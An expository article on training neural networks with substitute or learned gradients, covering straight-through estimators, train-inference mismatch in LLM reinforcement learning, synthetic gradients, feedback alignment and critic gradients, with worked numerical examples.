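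If the target had been 0, the error would have vanished once the output reached 0, and w would have stopped changing. The coarse gradient contains the real error as a factor, so it is zero wherever the network fits every example exactly. The bias therefore vanishes there along with the true gradient, as the relative-bias condition requires. Problems arise when some error is unavoidable, as it usually is for a network with only a few bits.

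The real forward pass also lets the trainer see the true training loss at every step, so anyone running this example could keep the weight from step 11. Someone who trains against a frozen reward model sees only the proxy's score.

### A theorem for a network with binary units

Yin and colleagues analysed a network of m binary units that share one weight vector w. Each unit looks at one patch Zᵢ of the input, and the output is

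v₁σ(Z₁·w) + … + vₘσ(Zₘ·w)

where σ(s) is 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts both w and v. The labels come from a "teacher" network of the same form with weights w* and v*, so a perfect solution exists. The inputs are Gaussian random numbers, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all possible inputs.

This average has a slope in w, although the loss on any single input has none. Turning w slightly changes the output for a small share of inputs, so the average changes smoothly with the angle θ between w and w*. Backpropagation cannot compute that slope, even with more data, because it averages the gradients for the individual inputs, and these are all zero.

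The analysis covers three substitutes. The derivative of the identity is 1 everywhere. The derivative of ReLU, the common activation max(s, 0), is 1 for positive s and 0 for negative s. The derivative of the clipped ReLU, which stops rising at 1, is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere. For ReLU, the inner product of the expected coarse gradient with the true gradient in w is

sin θ · (v·v*)² / (2(2π)^(3/2)‖w‖)

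This inner product is never negative, so to first order a step against the coarse gradient does not increase the loss. The coarse gradient's squared length is at most a constant times the sum of this inner product and the squared length of the true gradient in v, so the coarse gradient shrinks as training approaches a stationary point. Yin and colleagues use these two facts to prove that the loss falls at every step and that training converges to a saddle point or a minimum, provided that the step size is small enough and w stays away from zero. The clipped ReLU has the same guarantee.

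The identity also passes the test of direction, with an inner product twice as large. It fails on length. For some teachers the loss has a poor local minimum at which w points exactly the wrong way, and there the identity's coarse gradient has length

2(m − 1)(v*₁ + … + v*ₘ)² / (√(2π)(m + 1)²)

This is nonzero whenever there is more than one unit and the teacher's output weights do not sum to zero. Training may approach such a minimum, but the loss then rises and training moves away. Training on a coarse gradient can therefore fail to converge even when that gradient agrees with the true gradient in direction.

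The theorem by itself doesn't show that this does any harm. Take two units and v* = (1, 0). The loss is 1/6 at the poor local minimum and zero at the global minimum. At the poor minimum, the identity's coarse gradient has length 0.09, and its update moves w towards the correct w*. The ReLU's coarse gradient is zero there, so ReLU training can stay at the poor minimum permanently. At the global minimum, the error and all three coarse gradients are zero.

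### Experiments with image classifiers

Real networks rarely have a perfect solution, and experiments on them show the damage that a poor substitute can do. Yin and colleagues trained two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They quantized the activations, which are the numbers passed from layer to layer, and kept the weights at full precision. Each run started from a trained full-precision network and made 200 passes over the data. These are the accuracies on validation images:

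| Network | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| VGG-11 | 4 | 90.19% | 92.01% | 92.08% |
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

A low accuracy might only mean that training got stuck on the way to a good solution. To check, Yin and colleagues started from the good 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions that the ReLU and the clipped ReLU had found, and continued training with the identity at a tiny learning rate of 0.00001. The training loss and the validation error both rose significantly within 20 passes. After 200 more passes at normal learning rates, the network had reached a much worse solution. The starting points were still good, since the loss function does not depend on the substitute, but training moved away from them because the identity's coarse gradient wasn't zero there.

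ReLU also pushed the 2-bit ResNet-20 away from good solutions, but more slowly. The theorem guarantees convergence for ReLU in the small network, but this evidently does not extend to deep networks. The clipped ReLU probably does better because it matches the quantized activation at the top of its range. Once a unit reaches its highest level, raising its input further does not change its output, and the clipped ReLU's derivative there is zero. With the other two substitutes, training keeps adjusting the weights as if the output could still rise.

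### Gradients that belong to no function

A fixed proxy model supplies the gradient of its own loss, so descent usually settles at the proxy's optimum, even if the evaluator's optimum is elsewhere. A coarse gradient, by contrast, combines the real network's error with the derivative of a different network. Yin and colleagues point out that the result is generally not the gradient of any function.

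A small case makes this easy to check. Suppose a binary unit has output vσ(w) and target y, with loss ½(vσ(w) − y)². For positive w the output is v, and with a substitute derivative of 1 the coarse gradient is

v − y in the direction of v

v(v − y) in the direction of w

No smooth function has these slopes. If one did, the rate at which the v-slope changes with w would equal the rate at which the w-slope changes with v. But the v-slope doesn't depend on w, so its rate of change is 0, while the w-slope changes with v at the rate 2v − y. The two rates are equal only at v = y/2.

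If every step of gradient descent lowers a function, training can't return to where it started. A coarse gradient isn't the gradient of any function, so training could cycle, though it may also settle. In this case it stops if v reaches y while w is positive, because the error is then zero.

With one parameter, a coarse gradient is always the derivative of some function, because a slope defined along a line can be integrated. The rounding unit's coarse gradient, Q(w) − 0.3, is the slope of a bowl-shaped function made of straight segments. Its lowest point is at w = 0.5, the threshold around which the weight kept moving. The unit therefore behaved as if it were training on a fixed proxy with a misplaced optimum, located where the real output jumps.

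There are less trivial exceptions. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, considers a network of binary units with fixed output weights, trained with the identity substitute to sort inputs into two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. If all the trainable weights start at zero and the network is wide enough, every unit's weights stay proportional to a single vector u. That vector follows exact stochastic subgradient descent (the equivalent of gradient descent for functions with kinks) on the loss

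max(0, −y u·x)

This is the perceptron loss, whose gradient changes u only after a mistake or a tie. It is convex, so training with the coarse gradient here is as well behaved as solving a convex problem, even though the network's own loss is piecewise constant.

Ying uses this to bound the error on new data, which the earlier convergence theorems did not address. Suppose inputs have length at most R and some linear rule separates the classes with a margin of γ. After one pass over n examples, a randomly chosen set of weights from the run has an expected error rate of at most R²/(γ²n). With R/γ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1%. The margin is essential because the perceptron's loss reaches its minimum of zero at u = 0, which classifies nothing. The equivalence depends on starting from zero and keeping the output layer fixed, whereas Yin and colleagues train both layers.

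Training may also fail to settle when the weights are quantized instead of the activations. Ying cites an example by Bai, Wang and Liberty in which BinaryConnect, a straight-through method for binary weights, fails to converge on a convex loss. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) summarizes an older theorem for binary weights, which assumes strong convexity and still guarantees only that the averaged weights come near the minimum. The rounding unit behaves similarly, with a sensible average but individual steps that keep jumping.

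### Very few bits

How wrong is the substitute derivative? Tan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost*, compare it with the slope of a smoothed loss, which averages the loss over small random changes to the weight before rounding. They take one weight and a loss of G·Q(w), for which the straight-through slope is G everywhere. Let Δ be the spacing between levels, ε the size of the random changes, and tε the distance from the weight to the nearest threshold. The smoothed slope is then at most

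(G/√(2π)) · (Δ/ε + 2t + 2/t) · e^(−t²/2)

and the bias is at least G minus this amount. With ε at a tenth of the spacing, a weight halfway between two thresholds has t = 5, and the smoothed slope is at most 0.00003G. Practically the whole coarse gradient is then bias. Tan and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable at low bit widths, and they estimate slopes from forward passes alone instead.

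The bound is correct but makes the estimator look worse than it is. Moving w by one full spacing changes Q(w) by the same amount, so the smoothed slope must average G over the interval, although it is almost zero in the middle and about 4G at a threshold. The straight-through slope, G, therefore matches the smoothed slope on average despite being wrong nearly everywhere. The average may matter more than the local slope, because training accumulates small updates in the full-precision weight until it crosses a threshold. This argument assumes the loss is linear in the rounded weight. That assumption failed with the target of 0.3, where the error changed sign from one level to the next and the weight never settled.

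In *StableQAT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a substitute derivative that follows the staircase more closely. At their default setting, it is about 0.03 in the middle of an interval and rises to 1 at a threshold. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, with its weights at 2 to 4 bits, and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks. In a short 3-bit run with a low learning rate, their method scored 45.18 and ParetoQ, a strong straight-through method, scored 38.92. With twice the data and 20 times the learning rate, their method scored 60.12 and ParetoQ scored 59.57. The original 16-bit model scored 60.45, and rounding it to 3 bits without further training gave 33.81.

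At 3 bits, a better training schedule improved the straight-through result by about 21 points, while a better substitute derivative added 6 points under the poor schedule and less than 1 under the good one. At 4 bits, the straight-through model reached 60.96, slightly above the 16-bit original, though it had also had 20 billion tokens of extra training. Training was still unstable at 2 bits, where Chen and colleagues report that the existing methods' results varied more between runs and that some runs collapsed.

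The quantizer's settings also affect the course of training. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) studied linear regression with rounded weights and inputs in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*. As the number of weights grows, the randomness averages out and the error follows a differential equation. The error plateaus, drops sharply and then levels off. The range of values the quantizer covers determines how long the plateau lasts, so someone who stopped early could conclude that the estimator had failed. With very few bits, the error does not fall steadily and training takes longer. However, the researchers also found settings in which quantization keeps training stable at higher learning rates.

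One of their simulations shows the rounding unit's behaviour on a large scale, with 3,000 weights, three allowed levels (−2, 0 and 2) and a true value of 1 for every weight. The full-precision weights gathered around 1, which is also the threshold between the levels 0 and 2.

### Gradients taken at the rounded weights

The most favourable account of the estimator comes from Li and colleagues, who study rounded weights. Write f for the loss as a function of the weights the network actually uses. Each update is

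w(next) = w − η∇f(Q(w))

The gradient is exact at the rounded weights Q(w), but the update applies it to the full-precision weights w. The alternative is to train at full precision and round at the end. This is ordinary proxy training, because the unrounded network supplies both the loss and the gradient, and the rounded network only determines the final result.

Li and colleagues picture the loss as a river valley with a broad, nearly flat floor and steep walls. A one-dimensional slice across the valley shows the difference. Let the loss be zero when |y| is below 0.8 and 5(|y| − 0.8)² beyond that, and let y round to whole numbers. Suppose full-precision training has left y at 0.6. The slope there is zero, so more full-precision training won't change y, but rounding moves it to 1, partway up the wall, where the loss is 0.2 and the slope is 2. The straight-through update applies this slope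 to the full-precision y, lowering it until it drops below 0.5. Then y rounds to 0, where the loss and the slope are both zero, and training stops.

Their theorem generalizes this to many dimensions. If the valley floor is wide enough compared with the rounding error, and the walls are steep enough, the rounded weights return to the low-loss region within a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size. The theorem does not show that the weights stay there.

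In Li and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of straight-through training depended on the number of bits per weight. They gave ResNet-20 either 20 passes of straight-through training or 20 more passes at full precision followed by AdaRound, a method that learns which way to round each weight. With 2-bit weights, straight-through training reached 87.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the alternative 84.51%. With 3 bits the two were almost level, at 91.19% and 91.08%, and with 4 bits the alternative was slightly ahead, at 91.87% against 91.75%. This fits the valley picture, because finer rounding rarely takes the weights off the valley floor. On ImageNet, which is harder, a small transformer with 3-bit weights reached 66.6% with straight-through training and 56.7% with extra full-precision training followed by rounding, although the second figure comes from a single run.

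In a single experiment on a 213-million-parameter language model, straight-through training changed the weights in a direction about 92° from the change made by a leading rounding method. Training had therefore reached a different solution, which a more careful version of the same rounding would have been unlikely to produce.

The earlier results are compatible with these. Yin and colleagues quantized activations, so their coarse gradient passed through a substitute derivative at every layer, and a poor substitute could distort it each time. With rounded weights and exact activations, backpropagation through the layers is exact, and the only substitution is in the update, which treats a change in w as an equal change in Q(w).

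### Two engines for one language model

Reinforcement learning for language models often has a related mismatch, because a fast inference engine samples the responses that get scored and a separate training engine computes the gradient. Both load the same weights, but their arithmetic differs, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. The update averages r(x, y)∇log π(y|x), where π is the training engine's distribution, over responses from the inference engine, and this biases the policy gradient. A common correction reweights the samples by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exact ratio removes the bias from each word's update but can become very large where the engines disagree sharply, so practical methods cap it and accept some bias.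 Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to rounding in the bfloat16 number format. This rounding does little harm when it affects only the gradient, but here the errors build up over a long response. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision, made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. They also trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. With bfloat16, the standard policy-gradient method GRPO peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the software, and then collapsed. The best such correction with bfloat16 reached 95%, and FP16 reached 99%.

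*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the cause with an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. With the ordinary engine, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward began to decline after step 280 and fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matched engine and no other change, it reached 0.753. In the first ten steps of a smaller run with the ordinary engine, 17.3% of the updates to word probabilities went in the wrong direction, given the scores. With the matched engine, none did. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports that the numerical part of this bias stays roughly constant during training, so a trainer can estimate and subtract it. With an 8-bit inference engine, the plain policy gradient ended at 26.4%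 accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. Subtracting the bias raised this to 46.5%, the same as training without the mismatch. When the inference engine used outdated weights, the same correction reached only 12.2%, because the mismatch from outdated weights grows with every update.

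## Synthetic gradients: a small model that learns to predict the gradient

A straight-through estimator uses a substitute derivative chosen before training, but a proxy can also learn to predict the gradient during training. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind attached a small model to a layer of a neural network and trained it to predict the gradient that backpropagation would later compute there. They called its output a synthetic gradient. The evaluator here is the network's real loss, whose exact gradient is available, but only after a delay.

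In *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016) proposed synthetic gradients to address a delay in backpropagation that they call locking. A layer can't update its weights until every later layer has run, the loss is known and the errors have propagated back to it. Locking matters most when parts of a system run on different machines or at different speeds, because the fast parts have to wait for the slow ones.

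### How the predictor learns alongside the network

Write h for the activations that a layer passes upwards, L for the loss, and θ for the parameters of that layer and the layers below it. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ is ∂L/∂h multiplied by ∂h/∂θ. The second factor depends only on the lower layers, so it is available at once. The first depends on the rest of the network, and this is the part that the small model M predicts. Its input is h, sometimes with the correct label y, and its output has one number for each activation. A training step goes as follows:

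1. The lower layers compute h.
2. M predicts ĝ = M(h, y), and the lower layers immediately update with ĝ in place of ∂L/∂h.
3. The upper layers finish the forward pass and update by ordinary backpropagation, which also produces the true g = ∂L/∂h.
4. M takes a gradient step to reduce ‖ĝ − g‖².

M starts by predicting zero, so the lower layers hardly change at first. M has to keep learning because each update to the upper layers changes the gradient it predicts.

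With a predictor after every layer, no layer has to wait for a full backward pass. The topmost predictor learns directly from the real loss, and each of the others learns to match the synthetic gradient from one layer up, backpropagated through that single layer. Learning from other predictions is called bootstrapping, and reinforcement learning uses it to estimate future rewards.

### The experiments of 2016

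Jaderberg and colleagues trained networks of several depths on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a predictor after every layer. For comparison, they also tried a running average of old gradients, and no gradient from above at all. These are the test errors:

| Layers | Backpropagation | Synthetic, with labels | Synthetic, without labels | Old gradients | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
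| 3 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 19.0% | 21.4% |

Without the label, M can at best predict the gradient averaged over the labels an image might have, and the results got worse as the network got deeper. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network had an error of 42.0% with backpropagation, 46.8% with predictors given the label, and 49.7% with predictors not given it.

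Jaderberg and colleagues found that the predicted gradients were poor, but the classifiers still trained. On average, the predictions were almost at right angles to the true gradients, with a cosine similarity only slightly above zero. An update adds up the predictions for a whole batch, so errors on individual examples can partly cancel.

The method did best on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Training usually backpropagates through a short window of steps and treats the gradient from beyond the window as zero. Zero is itself a proxy gradient, and a learned prediction easily improves on it. On a task that required repeating a sequence several times, a network with a three-step window could handle a length of 5 without synthetic gradients, 33 with them, and 59 when it also had to predict its own later synthetic gradients. When predicting English text letter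 by letter, a network with a five-step window, synthetic gradients and this extra prediction task matched one trained with an ordinary 20-step window.

In another test, a fast network passed messages to a slower one that ran once for every four steps of the fast network. Synthetic gradients let the fast network update every four steps, instead of every 16 with full backpropagation. The fast network reached its final accuracy in under half as many steps, and the slow network ended up about as accurate as with full backpropagation.

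There is less evidence that the method saves time on an ordinary network. *Benchmarking Decoupled Neural Interfaces with Synthetic Gradients* (Bisong, 2017) reports that a four-layer MNIST network trained 2.9 times as fast with synthetic gradients as with backpropagation over 500,000 iterations, but reached 95.8% accuracy rather than 97.6%. Over 100,000 iterations, it trained only 1.4 times as fast. The backpropagation run took almost nine times as long for five times the iterations, so something other than the method probably affected the timings.

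### Which solutions survive

Training a network jointly with its gradient predictor can stop at points where training the network alone would not. *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues, 2017) defines a stationary point of the joint system as one where the true gradient for the upper layers, the synthetic update to the lower layers, and the gradient of the predictor's own loss are all zero.

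Their first proposition is that each stationary point of the original network remains stationary if the predictor can produce the true ∂L/∂h there for every example. They prove this by giving the predictor the parameters that produce those gradients. Its error is then zero, so it stops changing, and the lower layers receive the true gradient, which gives them a zero update.

The predictor only needs to be exact at a stationary point to preserve it. If the network fits every example perfectly, the true gradients are all zero, and even a very simple predictor can output zero. A linear predictor can also be exact at the stationary points of linear networks trained on squared error. In other cases, a predictor that is too simple may remove some of the original solutions.

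A linear predictor's output, hA + yB + C, is the slope of a quadratic function of h, so at any moment the lower layers are descending a quadratic approximation of the loss. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the predictor keeps refitting the approximation as training proceeds. Czarnecki and colleagues found that networks trained this way could even memorize random labels.

### A false equilibrium

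The joint system can also have stationary points that the original network lacks. Czarnecki and colleagues give an example with four inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model that outputs ax + b. The loss is the sum of |ax + b| over the inputs, which is lowest at a = b = 0. The predictor sits between the output and the loss. It is a single trainable number c, used as the predicted gradient for every input.

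Suppose a = 1 and b = 0. The outputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the loss is 6. The slope of |p| is −1 for negative p and 1 for positive p, so the true gradients at the four outputs are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The value of c with the smallest squared error is their average, which is 0. The synthetic gradients for the two parameters are then

for a: c × (−2 − 1 + 1 + 2) = 0

for b: 4c = 0

Nothing changes any more. The true gradient for a, however, is (−1)(−2) + (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (1)(2) = 6.

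The same thing happens at every value of a when b = 0, so the false equilibria form a line. Under this predictor a can never change, because the inputs sum to zero. Starting from a = 1 and b = 3, all four outputs are positive, c moves towards 1, and b falls. The loss drops from 12 to 6. Once b is below 1, two outputs are positive and two are negative, so c returns to 0 and training stops. This would look like normal convergence to someone watching the loss. The warning sign is the predictor's mean squared error, which is 1, the same as a constant prediction of zero would give.

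The predictor can also use the output p, so that it predicts c + kp. At a = 1 and b = 0, the best fit is c = 0 and k = 0.6, with predictions of −1.2, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. All four are wrong, but they give a gradient for a of 0.6 × (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 6, which is correct. The errors of a least-squares fit sum to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by p, so here they cancel in the gradients for a and b. Adding k to the predictor therefore removes the false equilibria, but k has to keep changing, because its best value is 0.6/|a|, which grows without limit as a approaches its optimum.

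The first predictor received the true gradients at every step, but a single number could not represent the pattern in them, so more data would not have helped.

### How accurate the prediction has to be

Czarnecki and colleagues' second proposition gives a condition for convergence. Suppose the prediction error ‖ĝ − g‖ never exceeds ε and the size of ∂h/∂θ never exceeds K. Training then reaches a solution of the original problem if, at every step,

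εK ≤ ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ)) · ‖∂L/∂θ‖

for some fixed δ between 0 and 1. With δ = ½, for example, the error in the update may be at most a third of the true gradient. This is the relative-bias condition again, with no absolute bias, so the prediction error must vanish as training approaches a solution. At the false equilibrium above, the error in the gradient for a is as large as the gradient itself.

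Showing that a predictor will meet this condition is harder. For linear regression with a linear predictor, Czarnecki and colleagues prove convergence to the global optimum, provided the predictor's step size is well chosen and the network's steps are small enough. For deeper linear networks, they show only that suitable step sizes exist. In that proof, the lower layers stop updating whenever the prediction is too inaccurate and resume once it improves, which brings back some of the waiting the method was meant to remove. They have no such proof for nonlinear networks.

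### Where linear predictors failed

On artificial data with squared error, models with linear predictors finished within 0.00004 of the best possible loss. With logistic loss, they sometimes did much worse. When a flat boundary could separate the two classes perfectly, the final loss was 0.038 above the best possible with two input dimensions and 0.086 above it with 100. With random labels, the gap almost disappeared.

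The gradient of the logistic loss at output p is σ(p) − y, where y is 0 or 1. On separable data, training keeps reducing the loss by making the outputs larger in magnitude. As their range widens, σ looks more like a step over that range, and a straight line fits it poorly. For y = 1, the gradient is −0.27 at p = 1 and almost zero at p = 10. A straight line through those two values gives +0.30 at p = 20, which would push a correct output back down. Czarnecki and colleagues recommend building a σ into the predictor so that its shape matches the gradient of the loss.

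They also compared the loss implied by the predictor with the true loss in a six-layer nonlinear network. The two matched well at first but less well towards the end of training, with a significant drop when the true loss was around 0.001. The match was also worse in the lower layers, where predictors learn from other predictors. Inaccuracy does more harm late in training because the true gradient is small by then.

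Even when training with synthetic gradients succeeded, it produced different networks from backpropagation. On MNIST, networks with up to 50 hidden layers trained well with a predictor in the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues recorded the activations of 20-layer networks on 400 images and measured how similar the activations for different images were at each layer. Under backpropagation, the pattern of similarities had nearly reached its final form by the ninth layer, but with a predictor between every pair of layers, it kept changing up to the output. This difference, which a test score would not reveal, is not necessarily a defect, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse or inspect the intermediate layers.

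### A proxy that keeps learning and one that is frozen

In the earlier example with the loss ½x², continued learning lets x converge to the optimum at 0. Let the predictor again be a single number c, starting at 0, while x starts at −2. At each step x moves by −0.1c, and c moves halfway towards the true gradient, which is x. After 50 steps x is about −0.002 and still approaching 0. If we freeze c after five steps, it stays at −1.65. Then x rises by 0.165 at every step, passes the optimum about nine steps later and keeps rising.

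The same crude predictor succeeds or fails depending on whether the evaluator keeps correcting it. A constant predicts the gradient poorly across all x, but with continual correction it only has to be accurate at the current x. A frozen reward model isn't corrected, so it has to be accurate everywhere that training goes, which is one argument for updating it during training.

However, a proxy that keeps learning can settle with the network at a point where the proxy can't improve its fit and the network receives zero gradient, as in the example with four inputs. Such points depend on both models, whereas one could in principle find and check the stationary points of a fixed proxy loss before training.

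The network can also adapt to the predictor. Czarnecki and colleagues tried sending the predictor's error back into the lower layers, so that these learned to make their gradients easier to predict. This made training much more stable, although the layers had to wait for each other again. On simple classification tasks, the network could learn from this signal alone, without using the predicted gradients. Their explanation is that if the gradient is easy to predict from the activations, the activations probably also contain the right answer. This isn't guaranteed, because if a layer gave the same output for every image, the gradient would depend only on the label, and a predictor that received the label could predict it perfectly even if the network had learned nothing about the images.

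### Feedback alignment: the network adapts to fixed feedback

Backpropagation sends errors down through the same weights that carried the activations up, which seems implausible in the brain. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the downward weights with fixed random numbers, a method called feedback alignment. On simple tasks the results were similar to backpropagation, because the forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones.

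The earlier two-weight network, with output uv and loss ½(uv − 1)², shows how. With e = uv − 1, the true gradient is ve for u and ue for v. Feedback alignment keeps ue but replaces ve with be, where b is fixed at, say, 1. Suppose training starts at u = 0 and v = −0.5, so that v and b have opposite signs. The first updates raise u when they should lower it, and with small steps the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.71. But once u is positive, the updates also raise v, which becomes positive when u reaches 1. From then on the feedback has the right sign, and the loss falls to zero at about u = 1.52 and v = 0.66. The error e is exact throughout, so a perfect fit stops all updates, as it does with a straight-through gradient.

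This stops working in deep networks. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, trained AlexNet, an image classifier with several convolutional layers, on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Backpropagation reached 53.0% accuracy and feedback alignment 0.1%, which is chance. In a smaller network, they found that alignment with the true gradient rose early in training and then stalled. Over 100 consecutive steps, the gradients from backpropagation pointed in nearly 100 effectively different directions, while those from feedback alignment ended up with about 12. The researchers argue that such repetitive updates don't change the weights in enough ways for alignment to keep rising. Using the Muon optimizer, which evens out each update across directions, and normalizing the activations raised AlexNet's accuracy with feedback alignment to 20.2%, against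 56.6% for backpropagation with the same changes.

Feedback weights work far better when they are adjusted during training. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that two methods that do this brought ResNet-50, a much deeper network, to ImageNet errors of 23.4% and 23.9%, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation.

### Synthetic gradients since 2024

Interest in synthetic gradients has declined. *Is Backpropagation Optimal?* (Zhang, Tang and Koyejo, 2026) attributes this to the lack of any clear advantage over full backpropagation. Recent work has mostly looked for settings where backpropagation is impractical or its gradients are noisy.

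Pemberton and Costa (2024), in *BP(λ)*, returned to recurrent networks. With bootstrapping, predictions for the end of a sequence have to become accurate before those for earlier steps can. Their method carries forward a record of how earlier states affect later ones, so the predictor can learn from real errors without a backward pass. On a toy memory task, it handled sequences of length 90, compared with 38 for the best earlier version. Predictions were less accurate when the recurrent network was learning than when it was fixed, because learning changed the gradients being predicted. The computation also grows with the fourth power of the number of units, which rules out large networks unless someone finds a compressed version. Pemberton and Costa are partly interested in the brain because some neuroscientists think the cerebellum predicts error signals for the cortex.

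Zhang and colleagues found a reason to use synthetic gradients even when backpropagation is available. If n samples go into a gradient estimate, its expected squared error is

variance/n + bias²

Backpropagation is unbiased, but it passes on all the noise in the feedback. A predictor reduces the variance by averaging over similar past cases. This helps only if the feedback is uncertain and each unit's own inputs are nearly sufficient to predict its average gradient. In an idealized network where each unit receives k of d binary features, backpropagation's squared error is 2^(d−k) times the predictor's, or 128 times for d = 10 and k = 3.

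They tested this on digit recognition with a reward that was wrong 40% of the time. A sparsely connected network needed fewer samples when trained on a mixture of synthetic and backpropagated gradients than on backpropagated gradients alone. In maze tasks, the mixture helped when there were few samples per update. It also did better in a preliminary test on a GPT-style language model with noisy targets. These demonstrations are small, but they suggest that earlier studies, which used clean labels and densely connected networks, tested the method under the conditions where it helps least.

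*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned proxy with feedback alignment. Each block of layers gets a small network that imitates all the layers above the block. The method uses the small network's derivative to pass the real output error back to the block. The small network learns from the labels, so it never needs a true gradient. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32 reached 55.4% accuracy with this method, 40.1% when the small networks kept their random starting weights, and 68.0% with backpropagation. This comparison shows that training the small networks helps, but it doesn't test a proxy that is trained first and then frozen. On ImageNet, with the main network split into three blocks, the method reached 61.3%, against 69.2% for backpropagation. In tests on smaller models, Lin and colleagues also found that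 the small networks' outputs moved closer to those of the layers they imitated during training, but the gradients they supplied became no better aligned with those of backpropagation.

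## Accurate scores do not guarantee accurate gradients

Lin and colleagues' small networks came closer to the outputs of the layers they imitated without supplying better gradients. This can happen because two functions can have almost the same values but very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01·sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 100. Conversely, a function's values can be wrong while its slopes are right, since adding a constant changes every value but leaves the slope the same.

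Suppose the evaluator's loss is ½x², as before, and the proxy's loss is ½x² + 0.01·sin(10,000x). The two losses never differ by more than 0.01, so the proxy would look excellent if we compared their scores. But the proxy's slope is x + 100·cos(10,000x), which changes sign about every 0.0003. Gradient descent from x = −2 with very small steps stops in the nearest dip, less than 0.001 away, and the evaluator's loss stays at about 2. With a step size of 0.1, a single step can move x by 10. A proxy loss of ½x² + 1,000 is wrong by 1,000 everywhere, but its slope equals the evaluator's, so training on it would reach the evaluator's optimum.

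This problem arises only when training differentiates through the proxy, because policy gradient methods use the proxy's scores and not its gradients. Testing only the scores of such a proxy doesn't test the gradients that training will use.

Accurate scores do imply accurate slopes if the proxy's error varies slowly. Let the error be at most δ everywhere, and let its slope change at a rate of at most M. If the error has slope s at some point, that slope needs a distance of at least s/M on either side to fall to zero, and over those two stretches the error rises by at least s²/M. It can't rise by more than 2δ, so

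s ≤ √(2δM)

With δ = 0.01 and M = 1, the slope is off by at most 0.14. With the sine term, M is a million and the limit on the error is 141. Because of the square root, scores have to become a hundred times more accurate to guarantee slopes ten times more accurate. M is usually unknown, since the scores at test points don't determine what happens between them.

### Critics in reinforcement learning

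A robot's controller has to choose continuous actions, such as the torque for each motor. A deterministic policy π computes a single action a = π(s) from the current state s. A second model, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, where a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size, with γ slightly below 1. In 2014 David Silver and colleagues showed that the gradient of the policy's expected total reward is proportional to the average, over the states it visits, of

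∇_θπ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a), at a = π(s)

The first factor is how the action changes with the policy's parameters, which backpropagation computes exactly. The second is the slope of Q with respect to the action, which algorithms take from the critic.

Temporal-difference learning, the usual method of training a critic, only fits values. It moves the estimate for (s, a) towards r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and Q̂ is the critic. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, point out that the policy never uses these values to act or to improve, and that it improves using only their slopes.

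Silver and colleagues also gave conditions, called compatible function approximation, under which a learned critic introduces no bias. Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, state them as follows. The critic's slope must have the form ∇_θπ(s)ᵀw, where w is a list of adjustable weights, and w must minimize the mean squared error of that slope. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to w is zero, which means that

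average of ∇_θπ(s) · (∇ₐQ̂ − ∇ₐQ) = 0

The left-hand side is the bias of the policy gradient, up to a constant. The critic's slope can therefore be wrong in every state without biasing the gradient, as long as the errors cancel. The predictor c + kp worked in the example with four inputs because of the same kind of cancellation.

Few practical critics meet these conditions. The list w needs an entry for every policy parameter, a neural-network critic doesn't have the required linear form, and nobody observes the true slopes that w is supposed to fit. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that the resulting update may not point in a direction that improves the policy. They add that a function can fit every value in any finite set of samples exactly and still have arbitrary slopes at those points.

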